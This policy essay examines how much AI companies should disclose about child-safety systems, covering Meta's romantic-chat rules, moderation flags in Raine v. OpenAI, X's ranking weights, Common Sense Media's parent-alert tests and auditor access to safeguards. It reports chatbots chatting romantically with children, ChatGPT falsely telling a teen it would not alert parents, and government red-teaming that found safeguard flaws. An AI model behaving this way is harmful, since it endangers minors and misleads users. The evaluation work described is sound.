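Two US senators focused on this timing. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, Hawley (2025) complained that Meta had made retractions only after the rules came to light, and told the company to preserve its records for Congress. Markey had already written to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the company's chatbots in September 2023. He saw the delay as evidence that Meta had no regard for child safety, despite its public statements.

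A safeguard may need to be secret because people try to get past it, but that reason doesn't apply to a rule that permits something, since such a rule doesn't block anyone. Publishing the rule that allowed romantic chats would have shown parents what to expect from the product and would hardly have helped an attacker.

Other parts of such a document may deserve more protection. Willison (2025), in *15th August 2025*, found Meta's decision to keep the document confidential understandable but frustrating, because rulebooks like this are some of the best documentation of how a chatbot should behave. The document ran to more than 200 pages, and detailed examples of what reviewers should reject might help someone produce that material. Meta could have withheld those examples and still published what its chatbots were allowed to do with children.

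Writing rules for a chatbot also differs from moderating a social network. In Reuters' *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (2025), Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School distinguished between a platform that lets a user post troubling content and one that produces it. Meta's rule covered what its own chatbot could write to a child.

In *AI Companions & Harms to Children*, Nguyen, Meyer and Levine list measures that lawmakers might consider after the scandal. One is a requirement to regularly assess a chatbot's effect on child safety and share the results with independent auditors and government overseers. If the assessment had to cover the rules themselves, someone outside Meta could have seen them before a journalist obtained them.

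### The moderation scores in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that its moderation system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with a confidence score above 50% and 23 with a score above 90%.

*Child Safety Through Parental Authority* (Burtell and Thayer, 2026), a policy paper for the America First Policy Institute, reports that one user's flagged messages rose from about two a week in December 2024 to 20 a week by April. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems never stopped any of the conversations or notified his parents.

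If the scores are right, 181 messages would have exceeded a threshold of 0.5, and 23 would have exceeded even 0.9. The threshold's value can therefore explain very little. What happened after a message was flagged mattered more, and that depended on the routing rules and on whether any route led to a parent. OpenAI introduced parental controls only in September 2025, so before then no linked parent could receive an alert, however high the score.

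The complaint also alleges that a photograph showing Adam's preparations, which he sent shortly before he died, scored 0% for self-harm. No usable threshold would have caught it, because a threshold that low would have flagged everything. The allegations therefore describe two faults. The classifier failed to recognise the photograph, and the system did not act as his parents say it should have on hundreds of messages that the classifier did recognise.

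OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. In its November 2025 answer to the court, it argued that he had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms of use, and that he had been thinking about suicide for years before he used it. It also said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

That last claim and the complaint's account of the flags can both be true, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a crisis line while nobody at the company reads the conversation or contacts the family. Whether that is enough for a 16-year-old is a policy question, but parents could not have known to ask it before the lawsuit.

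### The weights in X's feed

X's recommendation system, which chooses the posts in a user's feed, shows what can disappear when a company publishes a formula without its numbers. In March 2023 the company, then called Twitter, released much of the system's code. The system estimates how likely a user is to react to a post in various ways, multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

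score = *w*₁ × *P*(like) + *w*₂ × *P*(reply) + … + *w*ₙ × *P*(report).

The 2023 release included the weights, including 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply, 75 for a reply that the post's author then responded to, and −369 for a report. The table applies three of these weights to two invented posts.

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 20% | 2% |
| Chance of a reply | 0% | 2% |
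| Score with 2023 weights | 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 13.5 = 0.28 |
| Score if a reply counted only 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.02 |
| Score with 2023 weights and a 0.1% chance of a report | 0.10 − 0.369 = −0.269 | 0.28 − 0.369 = −0.089 |

Researchers could conclude from the weights that the company valued a reply 27 times as much as a like. A post that drew enough replies could therefore rank above another post, even if users were ten times less likely to like it. Weighting replies this heavily is an editorial choice, because people also reply to posts that make them angry.

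But the release left out the trained models that produced the probabilities and the data behind them. Researchers couldn't calculate a real post's score or tell which kinds of post the system promoted. They also couldn't check whether the published weights stayed in use.

In January 2026, X released code for a new version of its post-ranking system, built around a model derived from Grok. It again published the weighted-sum formula and the list of reactions, but this time left out the weights. Readers could learn that likes and replies raise a post's score and that blocks and reports lower it, but not which of two posts would rank higher, because that depends on the weights.

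X has a security argument for withholding the weights, since spammers and marketers could design posts to provoke whichever reaction counts most. That argument is more persuasive than any security argument for hiding Meta's permission. X could compromise by publishing rough ratios between the weights or their order of importance, which would reveal most of the policy while giving marketers less to optimise for.

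### Publishing results in place of settings

Operators can reply that outsiders should judge a system by its results. If an operator publishes error rates, the number of alerts and its reasons for choosing a threshold, people may not need the threshold itself. Burtell and Thayer, writing as critics, take a similar position. They want AI companies to publish quarterly figures on how often their safeguards intervene, how many cases they miss and what happens to users who are minors, and they say their case doesn't depend on any particular threshold setting. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires reporting of error rates but not thresholds.

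Companies publish some enforcement totals. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported banning 11.4 million accounts in the same period. Totals like these show that a company is enforcing its rules, but not how many of its decisions were right or how many cases it missed.

OpenAI disclosed more in November 2026 about a new classifier for child abuse images. *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that in early tests with partners, the classifier flagged 48% fewer images but detected just as many abusive ones. A flagged image was therefore about twice as likely to be abusive (1 / 0.52 ≈ 1.9). Readers can tell from this, without knowing the threshold, that reviewers will waste less time, but they can't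 tell what share of abusive images the classifier misses.

An operator's reasons for choosing a threshold can reveal its value. If the operator said it considered a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, and its scores were accurate probabilities, anyone could calculate that the threshold was 0.1. Revealing the threshold would do the operator little harm where users can't see how their own messages score.

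The four cases differ in how much such publication would have exposed.

| Case | What the public didn't know | Would error rates, counts and reasons have exposed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge | How rarely OpenAI reported users to the police, and how it weighed their privacy | Largely: the yearly count and the reasons would have shown a cautious policy, though not this particular decision |
| Meta | That its rules allowed romantic chats with children | No, unless Meta had published the rule itself |
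| Raine | That, according to the complaint, hundreds of flags led to no alert | Yes, if OpenAI had published what happened after a flag |
| X | How much each reaction counts | Partly: X could have explained its priorities, but error rates don't apply |

An error rate would not have exposed Meta's rule because operators count errors against their own rules. If the rules allow a romantic reply to a child, a reviewer will mark that reply as correct. Meta could have reported an error rate of zero while its chatbots did what alarmed the senators. The public cannot interpret an error rate without knowing what counts as an error.

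In the Raine case, a good published figure for the classifier alone could have been misleading. Burtell and Thayer describe the more than 300 flags as correct, so those flags would have improved that figure. The useful figure would have been the share of flagged teenagers for whom a person reviewed the conversation or contacted a parent.

Nobody can calculate a reliable miss rate for police referrals. OpenAI can't know how many of the users it didn't report were dangerous, since most never attack anyone and some of those may have planned to but changed their minds. It could still publish how many accounts it banned for violence, how many of those its reviewers considered reporting and how many they reported. If published figures had shown about 20 reports a year, Canadian officials could have questioned the policy before February 2026.

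OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and update it every six months, as Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* also reported. Rijo points out that OpenAI hasn't committed to including referrals by country, banned accounts or the error rates of its age prediction. The first report will cover only July to December 2026. Unless OpenAI adds figures from before it changed its criteria, readers won't be able to tell how much difference the new policy has made.

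## What outside testers can establish without inside information

Until OpenAI publishes figures on its parent alerts, outsiders can judge them only by posing as teenagers in trouble and waiting to see whether an alert reaches the parent's account. Common Sense Media did this in 2026, and more than a dozen of its test accounts produced no alert. To interpret this result, the testers needed a fact that OpenAI had not published.

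### The same prompts before and after the launch

The alert test was part of a wider assessment. Common Sense Media had already tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts from 13 July to 17 August 2026. OpenAI announced the teen version on 18 August, and from 25 August to 28 September the testers ran the same prompts on accounts that had it. They sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half in each period.

The testers used 390 different mental health prompts. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of these called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a named kind of professional or a general medical service. The table shows how often replies to those 201 prompts contained each kind of help.

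| Content of the reply | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| General medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

If the replies are independent, the 10-point fall in hotline numbers has a margin of error of about 9 points, so it is probably not due to chance. The 3-point fall in the fourth row could easily be due to chance. Results for some topics changed much more than the averages. Hotline numbers fell from 63% to 3% of replies to prompts about depression, but rose from 4% to 58% of replies to prompts about drugs and alcohol. ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, although the experts thought none of those prompts called for one.

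Outsiders can measure all this well because they see each reply immediately and can collect hundreds, but they can't easily find the cause. Teenage accounts received fewer hotline numbers in the second period, but OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, and Common Sense Media acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of such a change from that of the teen settings.

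Common Sense Media also says that it did not test voice conversations, image generation or group chats, that all its accounts were in the San Francisco Bay Area, and that it did not calculate how often its reviewers agreed with each other. It has ties to OpenAI and to the regulation. The Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) notes that the OpenAI Foundation helps fund Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, which ran the tests, and that Common Sense Media sponsored Adam's Law. OpenAI checked a draft for factual errors but had no say over the findings.

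### More than a dozen accounts without an alert

For the alert test, the testers created more than a dozen free accounts with teenage ages. They linked each one to a parent's account before the first conversation and left all settings at their defaults.

The testers divided the accounts evenly among four invented teenagers: a 14-year-old with suicidal thoughts, a 13-year-old who harmed herself, a 17-year-old who was severely restricting her food and a 16-year-old who was purging. Each persona had a backstory and instructions for making her disclosures more serious over time. They ran each persona for less than 5 minutes, for 15, for 30 and for 45, and two of them for an hour.

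Every conversation included explicit disclosures, beginning in the first few exchanges. No alert arrived within OpenAI's one-hour target, or later.

Common Sense Media did receive four alerts in its longer testing of mental health prompts, from two other accounts.

| | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Age 13, linked to a parent | Another account, age 13, linked to a parent |
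| Prompts sent over several weeks | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that called for a crisis resource | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts received | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | 3 hours and 3 days after the first crisis-level disclosure | Both within an hour of testing on the topic |

Three alerts concerned suicide or self-harm and one concerned disordered eating. Neither of the two alerts after the launch included the time of the conversation that triggered it, and neither was followed by another, although the testers kept discussing the same subjects.

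The alerts seem to have become faster. Engadget reported that when Common Sense Media tested them in November 2025, they took between 24 and more than 48 hours, and some never came. But two alerts within an hour are too few to establish that OpenAI usually meets its target. Common Sense Media also compared ChatGPT with mental health apps designed for teenagers, where similar disclosures in its tests led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes.

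### Does an account's history matter?

In Common Sense Media's tests, accounts with weeks of crisis conversations produced alerts and new accounts did not. It concluded that alerts appear to depend on an account's accumulated history rather than on how serious a single disclosure is.

The accounts that produced alerts also had paid subscriptions, while the new accounts were free. The older accounts had sent many more messages, which could by itself explain much of the difference in alerts. After the launch, 251 prompts that called for a crisis resource led to two alerts, or about 0.8 per 100 prompts. Suppose each such message has a 0.8% chance of causing an alert whatever the account's history, so that older accounts receive more alerts only because they send more messages. If 12 new accounts sent 10 of these messages each, the chance of receiving no alerts would be 0.992^120, or about 38%.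 With 30 messages each, it would be about 6%.

This calculation may make the system look less sensitive than it is. If OpenAI avoids sending a parent several alerts about the same subject, most of the 251 prompts could not have triggered an alert. The eating-disorder alert is also evidence against the theory that alerts need a long build-up. OpenAI switched on alerts of this kind on 10 September, and the testers received theirs on 11 September, within an hour of raising the topic. The account's earlier conversations may have made the system more sensitive, but it still reacted quickly to a new subject.

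Common Sense Media tested alerts only on new accounts, but it extended its conclusion to a teenager who has used ChatGPT for months for homework and then discloses a crisis for the first time. Testers could run the same script on three sets of accounts: new ones, ones with months of homework use, and ones with weeks of crisis conversations. All would need the same kind of subscription and enough time after linking. If only the accounts with earlier crisis conversations produced alerts, that history would be the most likely explanation.

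OpenAI could settle the question by stating whether its system considers a single message, a whole chat or the account's history. This would disclose part of the safety architecture without revealing the score threshold.

### The three-hour wait

OpenAI objected to the alert test on different grounds. When it reviewed the draft, it told Common Sense Media that alerts start only about three hours after linking, and only some of the test accounts had been linked that long.

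On the day Common Sense Media published its assessment, the Los Angeles Times quoted OpenAI as saying most of the testing "may have begun and concluded before activation of parental controls was complete". A spokesperson was more definite in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), saying the testers "didn't wait long enough". Tom Siegel, who leads the institute, replied that several accounts had been linked for longer than the waiting period and still produced no alerts.

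By November, OpenAI was again using "may" in a statement to Marketplace, reported in *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026). It added that if the testing had come too early, it "would not establish whether parental safety notifications work as designed".

OpenAI's objection is right for the accounts that had not passed the three-hour mark, but it doesn't apply to the other accounts or to findings unrelated to alerts, such as the missing hotline numbers. OpenAI presumably has records of when each pair of accounts became active, so it could tell the testers which trials were valid.

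OpenAI also suggested to Engadget that a technical issue may have delayed alerts. This is a weaker defence than the waiting period, because starting a test too early is the tester's mistake, even if an understandable one, whereas a technical issue that delays alerts is a fault in the system and would affect families too.

The waiting period is an operating condition rather than a threshold, because it determines when the system works at all. Publishing it would hardly help a teenager avoid alerts, since it covers only the first few hours after a family links its accounts.

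OpenAI made the wait public only after the test. An earlier version of its help article explained how to link accounts and said that alerts were on by default, but did not mention the wait. The company added a mention of it to the current article after the dispute over the draft.

Common Sense Media formally asks a company for information before testing its product, according to its *How we conduct AI risk assessments*. Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* reports that it also confirmed with OpenAI before testing that the teen features were fully launched. But a feature can be generally available and still be inactive on a particular account, and testers are unlikely to ask about that difference unless they know that activation takes time.

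The accounts in the alert test never produced an alert, even after the waiting period must have ended. If OpenAI's explanation is correct and the wait was the reason, the system did not hold the test disclosures and alert the parent later. Parents who link accounts because they are worried about their child that evening would need to know this.

### What 12 silent trials can rule out

The number of valid trials matters because it determines how strong a conclusion the testers can draw. Suppose a conversation of a certain kind leads to an alert with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. The chance that *n* trials all produce no alert is

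(1 − *p*)^*n*.

At 95% confidence, we can rule out every value of *p* that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The highest value we can't rule out is therefore

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

With 12 trials, 0.05^(1/12) is about 0.78, so *p* could be as high as 22%. The formula also applies when every trial produces an alert. After 300 such trials, the rate of missed alerts could still be as high as about 1%.

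| Trials, all with the same result | Highest rate of the opposite result that remains possible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Twelve valid trials without an alert would be strong evidence that the system does not usually work. If half of such conversations led to an alert, the chance of 12 trials in a row without one would be only 1 in 4,096. The trials would not show that alerts never arrive, because more than one crisis in five could still lead to one.

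If only five of the accounts had been linked long enough, the upper limit would rise from 22% to 45%. The testers would still have good evidence that the alerts were unreliable, but they would know much less about how unreliable. Common Sense Media has not said how many accounts passed the three-hour mark, so nobody else can calculate the limit for its test.

Showing that a system is good is much harder. Common Sense Media expects a chatbot to detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures. To show with 95% confidence that parent alerts meet the same standard, testers would need to run 59 trials and get an alert in every one. If one alert failed to arrive, they would need 93 trials in total. Even 300 perfect trials would leave room for serious harm on a large service. They would still be consistent with a miss rate of about 1%, which would mean 100 missed crises if there were 10,000 real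 ones in a year (an invented figure).

Each trial also takes up to five hours, because testers must set up a new pair of accounts, wait three hours, converse for up to an hour and allow another hour for the alert to arrive. Running 300 trials one at a time would take up to 1,500 hours, although testers can run many side by side. OpenAI's reviewers would also have to read every test conversation that the classifier flagged, which could delay alerts about real teenagers.

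To measure false alarms, testers have to hold harmless conversations instead. In the earlier invented example, the low threshold wrongly flagged 2% of these and the high threshold 0.3%. In 300 such conversations, testers could expect about six false alarms with the low threshold and about one with the high threshold, which is just about enough to tell the two apart.

Outside testers cannot determine what share of alerts to parents reflect real crises, however many test conversations they run. That share depends on how common crises are among real users, which only the operator has the data to estimate.

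### When the numbers mislead

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. In the alert test, the same team used four personas with similar scripts in one region. If every account with the same persona would always get the same result, there were only four independent trials, and the upper limit rises from 22% to 53%. If one technical fault silenced all the accounts, the testers in effect had a single observation, and the limit is 95%.

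The result also applies only to conversations like those in the test. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), on chatbots and mental health, found that models often responded well to clear statements in short exchanges but performed much worse in long conversations. A tester who sent 300 single messages could report an excellent result that doesn't hold for teenagers who talk to a chatbot all evening. The personas in the alert test had longer conversations but were unusually explicit. A system that misses them will probably also miss a teenager who types only "I can't do this anymore", but a system that catches them may still miss that teenager.

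Trials from different weeks may have tested different systems. Half of the accounts in the alert test used personas with eating disorders, which could not have triggered an alert for that reason before 10 September. At least some of this testing probably happened after that date, because a screenshot from a 16-year-old's free, linked account is dated 17 September. In the middle of another crisis conversation, the tester saw a request to choose between two replies as feedback on a new version of ChatGPT. Testers may therefore have been using different versions on the same day.

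An operator might also recognise test accounts, since a new account that discusses nothing but suicide for an hour doesn't look much like a typical teenager's. A dishonest operator could give such accounts special care to pass the test, and an honest one could accidentally give them less care if its system gives less weight to accounts that look fake. There is no evidence that OpenAI did either, but the formula can't rule it out. Testers could reduce the risk by using older accounts with ordinary homework chats, which would also help them find out whether an account's history matters.

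### Chatbots that know a user's age

Common Sense Media also tested whether ChatGPT would detect a teenager who had registered as an adult. Testers created several accounts with a stated age of 19 and behaved like young teenagers for seven days. They sent about 1,000 different prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours, on subjects such as middle-school homework, summer camps, puberty and needing a lift from their parents.

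ChatGPT never moved any of these accounts to the teen version, even when the testers wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT repeated that age in its reply.

A larger audit, *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), found a similar gap at five companies. Between December 2025 and January 2026, researchers tested whether ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity could recognise children under 13, and whether they would then act on it. All five services' policies barred these children, except that Google let them use Gemini through accounts their parents supervised.

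The researchers wrote prompts in the voices of children aged 5, 7, 9 and 11, with spelling to match, and of teenagers and adults. Some of the children's prompts stated an age or school year, while others only hinted at it, such as by asking about a cartoon. After each prompt, the team asked the chatbot to guess the user's age. At the end of every chat, it asked for a short poem about dogs to check whether the chatbot would still answer. Some chats used only one prompt, and others used them all in order.

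It repeated everything three times, which came to 1,050 experiments and 4,890 exchanges. The table shows how often the chatbots guessed that a child was under 13.

| What the child's prompts revealed | One prompt per chat | Many prompts in one chat |
|---|---|---|
| Age or school year stated | 93% (280 of 300) | 99% (298 of 300) |
| Hints only | 19% (67 of 360) | 30% (107 of 360), reaching 42% (25 of 60) after the last hint |

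None of the chatbots blocked the user in any of the 720 experiments with a child persona. In two experiments, the chatbot suggested involving a trusted adult, but not to ask permission to use the chatbot.

For the 280 single-prompt chats in which a chatbot correctly placed a child who had stated an age or school year, the formula gives an upper limit of about 1% on the rate of blocking. But each company's chatbot probably follows the same rule every time, so for determining which companies block children, the audit is closer to five observations than to 280. It would support a stronger statement about these five products than about chatbots in general.

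The researchers describe the chatbots' behaviour as "willful ignorance". Their results show that the language models could often infer a child's age and that nothing visible followed, but they don't show why. The model that writes the replies may not be connected to the part of the system that restricts accounts, so a correct guess may never reach it. A company could still be at fault for not connecting them, but that is a criticism of its design, and testing replies can't reveal the company's motives.

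The team also had to test the chatbots without logging in, because it would otherwise have needed hundreds of accounts for each one. Several of the signals on OpenAI's published list come from an account's history, which a logged-out visitor doesn't have. The audit therefore can't show whether OpenAI's age model works for logged-in users.

Common Sense Media's test does cover accounts, but if the age of the account matters, as the same list suggests it may, seven days may be too short for the model to overrule a stated age of 19. OpenAI has not published how long a switch usually takes. The testers can say that a week of strong hints was not enough for these accounts, but they can't say whether a month would have been enough.

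### Which dangers lead to an alert

Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, tested alerts across a wider range of dangers: physical harm, pornography, violations of privacy, health advice, fraud, hate speech and malware. A language model drafted each prompt in a child's voice, and the team refined the prompts automatically. Human testers then entered them in ChatGPT through a child's account with parental controls on, while the team watched the linked parent's inbox.

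The team measured how often a session led to an alert, how often ChatGPT gave an inappropriate reply, how often it refused a harmless educational question, and how often it showed a visible warning or a safer alternative. A second language model judged the replies, and people checked some of its judgments.

The parent received no alerts about privacy, fraud, hate speech or malware. Physical harm triggered alerts most often, while pornography and health questions triggered them only sometimes. In two examples, the alerts arrived after 4 and 12 minutes, far sooner than in Common Sense Media's 2025 tests. ChatGPT also refused some harmless questions, such as ones about anatomy homework, without alerting parents.

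Ersoz and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why the system sent no alerts on four subjects. OpenAI may give priority to a few kinds of harm, its classifiers may be tuned to them, or its policy may exclude the rest. The team could not tell which was true because they tested the system as a black box. The third reason is the most likely, because none of the four subjects is on OpenAI's published list of grounds for an alert. If so, the alerts were missing because OpenAI chose not to cover those subjects. Parents may well want broader coverage, but improving the classifier would not provide it.

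The same list makes the alerts about pornography harder to explain, because pornography isn't a listed ground for an alert either. OpenAI's reviewers may have seen something else in those conversations, or the system may cover more than the company has stated. Without a published boundary, an alert about pornography would have looked like the system working properly, and nobody would have had a reason to question it.

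The paper reports its rates without the number of sessions behind them, so readers cannot tell how precise they are. An alert rate of 0% in 10 sessions is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%, but in 300 sessions the limit is about 1%. The sessions also came from one child account, so they were not independent. The team acknowledges that its prompts may not resemble real children's messages, that OpenAI's policies change over time, and that email delivery, rather than the safety system, may be why an alert goes missing.

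### Finding the part that failed

Besides the classifier and the reviewers, an alert depends on an active link between the accounts and on delivery. If these four steps are independent, the chance of an alert is

P(alert) = P(active) × P(flagged) × P(confirmed) × P(delivered).

A tester outside the company can measure only the share of crises that lead to an alert to the parent. Suppose it is 20%. The classifier might flag only 20% of crises, with everything else working perfectly, or it might flag 95% of them while the reviewers confirm only about one in five. The tester can't tell these cases apart, because parents receive alerts at about the same rate in both. The first system needs a better classifier or a lower threshold, and the second needs different instructions for its reviewers.

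Testers know from the published architecture that these steps exist, and so which explanations they have to consider. They can also use it to remove some of the doubt themselves. Because they know about the waiting period, they can link the accounts a day early and take P(active) to be close to 1. They can have alerts sent by both text message and email to check for delivery problems. They can't separate the effects of the classifier from those of the reviewers without OpenAI's help.

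Published rules also make some disputable results clear. In one of Common Sense Media's tests, ChatGPT promised to keep a violent role-play non-graphic and then wrote the scene. People could disagree about whether a non-graphic scene is acceptable for a 17-year-old, but OpenAI's rules for under-18 users exclude first-person violent role-play even when it is non-graphic. ChatGPT also told a tester on a linked account that it would not contact parents, although alerts were switched on. Only someone who knows about the alerts can recognise that statement as false. The error is serious because a teenager might rely on the statement when deciding what to confide.

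Knowing the threshold would have added almost nothing to any of these tests, because testers can't see how their messages score. They needed to know how long activation takes, when each kind of alert went live and whether the account's history counts. OpenAI could also have told them whether the classifier flagged each conversation from the accounts in the alert test, and whether a reviewer saw it. With that information, testers could have located the fault in a dozen trials, which they could not do even in 300 trials by watching only the parent's inbox.

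## What confidential access gives auditors and regulators

Confidential access falls between publishing a safety system's settings and keeping them inside the company. A few vetted people see the thresholds, prompts and records, and agree not to pass them on. For example, OpenAI could have told Common Sense Media what happened to each silent test account without telling anyone else.

An auditor could also study real conversations, which outside testers never see. In the earlier invented example of a chatbot with 100,000 conversations and 100 real crises, the low threshold leaves 97,910 conversations unflagged, including 10 missed crises. An auditor who read 1,000 of these at random would have about a 10% chance of finding any of the missed crises. If the auditor can see the classifier's scores, they can start with the conversations just below the threshold, where most of the misses will be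 if the classifier is reasonably good. They would still need to check some low-scoring conversations. The photograph that Adam Raine sent shortly before he died scored 0%, according to his family's complaint.

An auditor can check the value of a threshold without reading anyone's chats. To measure how many real crises it misses, however, somebody outside the company would have to read teenagers' conversations about suicide. Removing names helps protect their privacy, but a long conversation can still identify a person.

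### Three levels of disclosure

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* sets out three levels of disclosure about safeguards. The paper is about testing whether a model could help with things like cyberattacks, but the levels would also suit a test of parent alerts.

| Level | What evaluators receive | What they can check | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
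| Minimal | A list of safeguards and the types of incident the company tracks | Whether the company has a safeguard for each expected danger | Little that would help an attacker |
| Substantial | Architecture of the filters, error figures and thresholds | Gaps in coverage, and whether monitoring is as reliable as the company says | Design details and the point at which a filter acts |
| Comprehensive | The classifiers, the data used to train them and rules on staff access | Whether the safeguards survive tests aimed at their weak points | Test prompts and technical details that attackers could use directly |

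The paper is inconsistent about thresholds. It puts them in the middle level here, but when it combines these disclosures with different kinds of model access, evaluators get thresholds only at the highest level. They would get the architecture and error figures even at the lowest level.

Giving the threshold to an evaluator with middle-level access may make little difference, because they can already see how the classifier responds to each message. If the responses include scores, the evaluator can find the threshold in about seven tests, so withholding it mostly wastes their time.

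The paper proposes limiting leaks by having evaluators view filters and thresholds in a monitored environment. Their accounts would give them access only to the files they needed and expire after an agreed period, and a log would record what they did. Companies could also use non-disclosure agreements and on-site reading rooms, as other industries do.

These controls protect a classifier better than they protect a threshold, because a visitor to a reading room can memorise a number such as 0.64 but not a classifier's weights. No log would show that the visitor had passed the number on. The operator could change the threshold after the audit, but the audit would then describe a setting no longer in use.

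Evaluators also need enough time to use what they receive. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risks. According to the paper, outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

### What government testers received

In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI described how they had given non-public information about their safeguards to two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The arrangements were voluntary. Neither company described government tests of its safeguards for teenagers.

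Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the testers received:

- several versions of its classifiers, some of them before release
- details of the safeguard architecture and the weaknesses Anthropic already knew about
- detailed content policies, including specific prohibited requests
- direct access to classifier scores
- versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected

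The testers found a range of weaknesses. One led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of just fixing that flaw. Anthropic said the documents had let the teams focus on the most valuable areas "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses".

*Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access for AISI, which tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of the safeguards, its internal policy and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some safeguards during testing so that AISI could examine parts of the system individually. People testing parent alerts from outside can't switch parts of the system off, so they can't tell a poor classifier from an overly strict reviewer.

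AISI's work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded by changing its products, enforcement and classifier training. CAISI separately found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can act on the web, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) confirmed in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that its evaluations had benefited from non-public tools and safeguard details. But all three accounts come from organisations that took part, and none compares its results with those of a team that lacked this access. The access probably did help, since testers who can see scores and switch off individual parts of the system need far fewer attempts to find a fault.

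OpenAI also acknowledged that some of the failures AISI found would have been much harder for malicious users to discover. The number of reports may therefore overstate the immediate danger to the public. Fixing these flaws was still worthwhile, because an attacker who later obtained the design might have found them too.

According to OpenAI, by the end of testing, developing an attack that got past the whole system required sophisticated methods and set off many flags. OpenAI would therefore probably detect and ban an attacker before the attack was ready. This information is useful to the public and doesn't reveal any thresholds. It would be more convincing if AISI itself had published the number of flags and attempts.

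#### Losing access

A government body that depends on voluntary access can lose it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic left AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time when it released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that nobody outside the US had access.

Later that month, the US government asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Britain regained access in October. In NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he was confident Britain could test the latest models, but added that a country relying on others' technology had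 to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome."

### Auditors and the companies they audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more formal scheme in which independent auditors would use non-public information to check the leading AI companies' safety claims and judge their practices against the law, industry standards and the companies' own policies. One of the scheme's four risk categories includes addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm, so an audit could cover teenage users.

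One proposal is for auditors to examine the company as a whole, because testing one component can give the wrong impression of the system. For parent alerts, that would mean looking at the reviewers' instructions and working hours as well as the classifier. Even if the classifier catches 95% of crises, alerts may reach parents too late to help if no one reviews its flags until morning.

The scheme has four assurance levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. At the first, which the paper describes as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor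 the fourth is feasible yet.

The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board, and in some cases regulators, would see the full report. The public version should at least mark what is missing, as California already requires for documents on catastrophic risk.

An audit can also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that findings should lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. OpenAI switched on alerts for eating disorders on 10 September 2026, so an audit from August would have described a different system. An auditor could state that its findings apply only until the operator changes the threshold, the safety prompt or the reviewers' instructions. The operator would then have to announce each change, but would not have to disclose the new setting.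 It might also be able to prove cryptographically that a setting had stayed the same.

The paper has several authors from organisations that evaluate AI systems and that could gain business from more auditing. But it also proposes rules that would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

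#### How evaluators work now

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, from September 2026, describes conditions far from this ideal. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days but got four, and had to reduce the scope of its assessment. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

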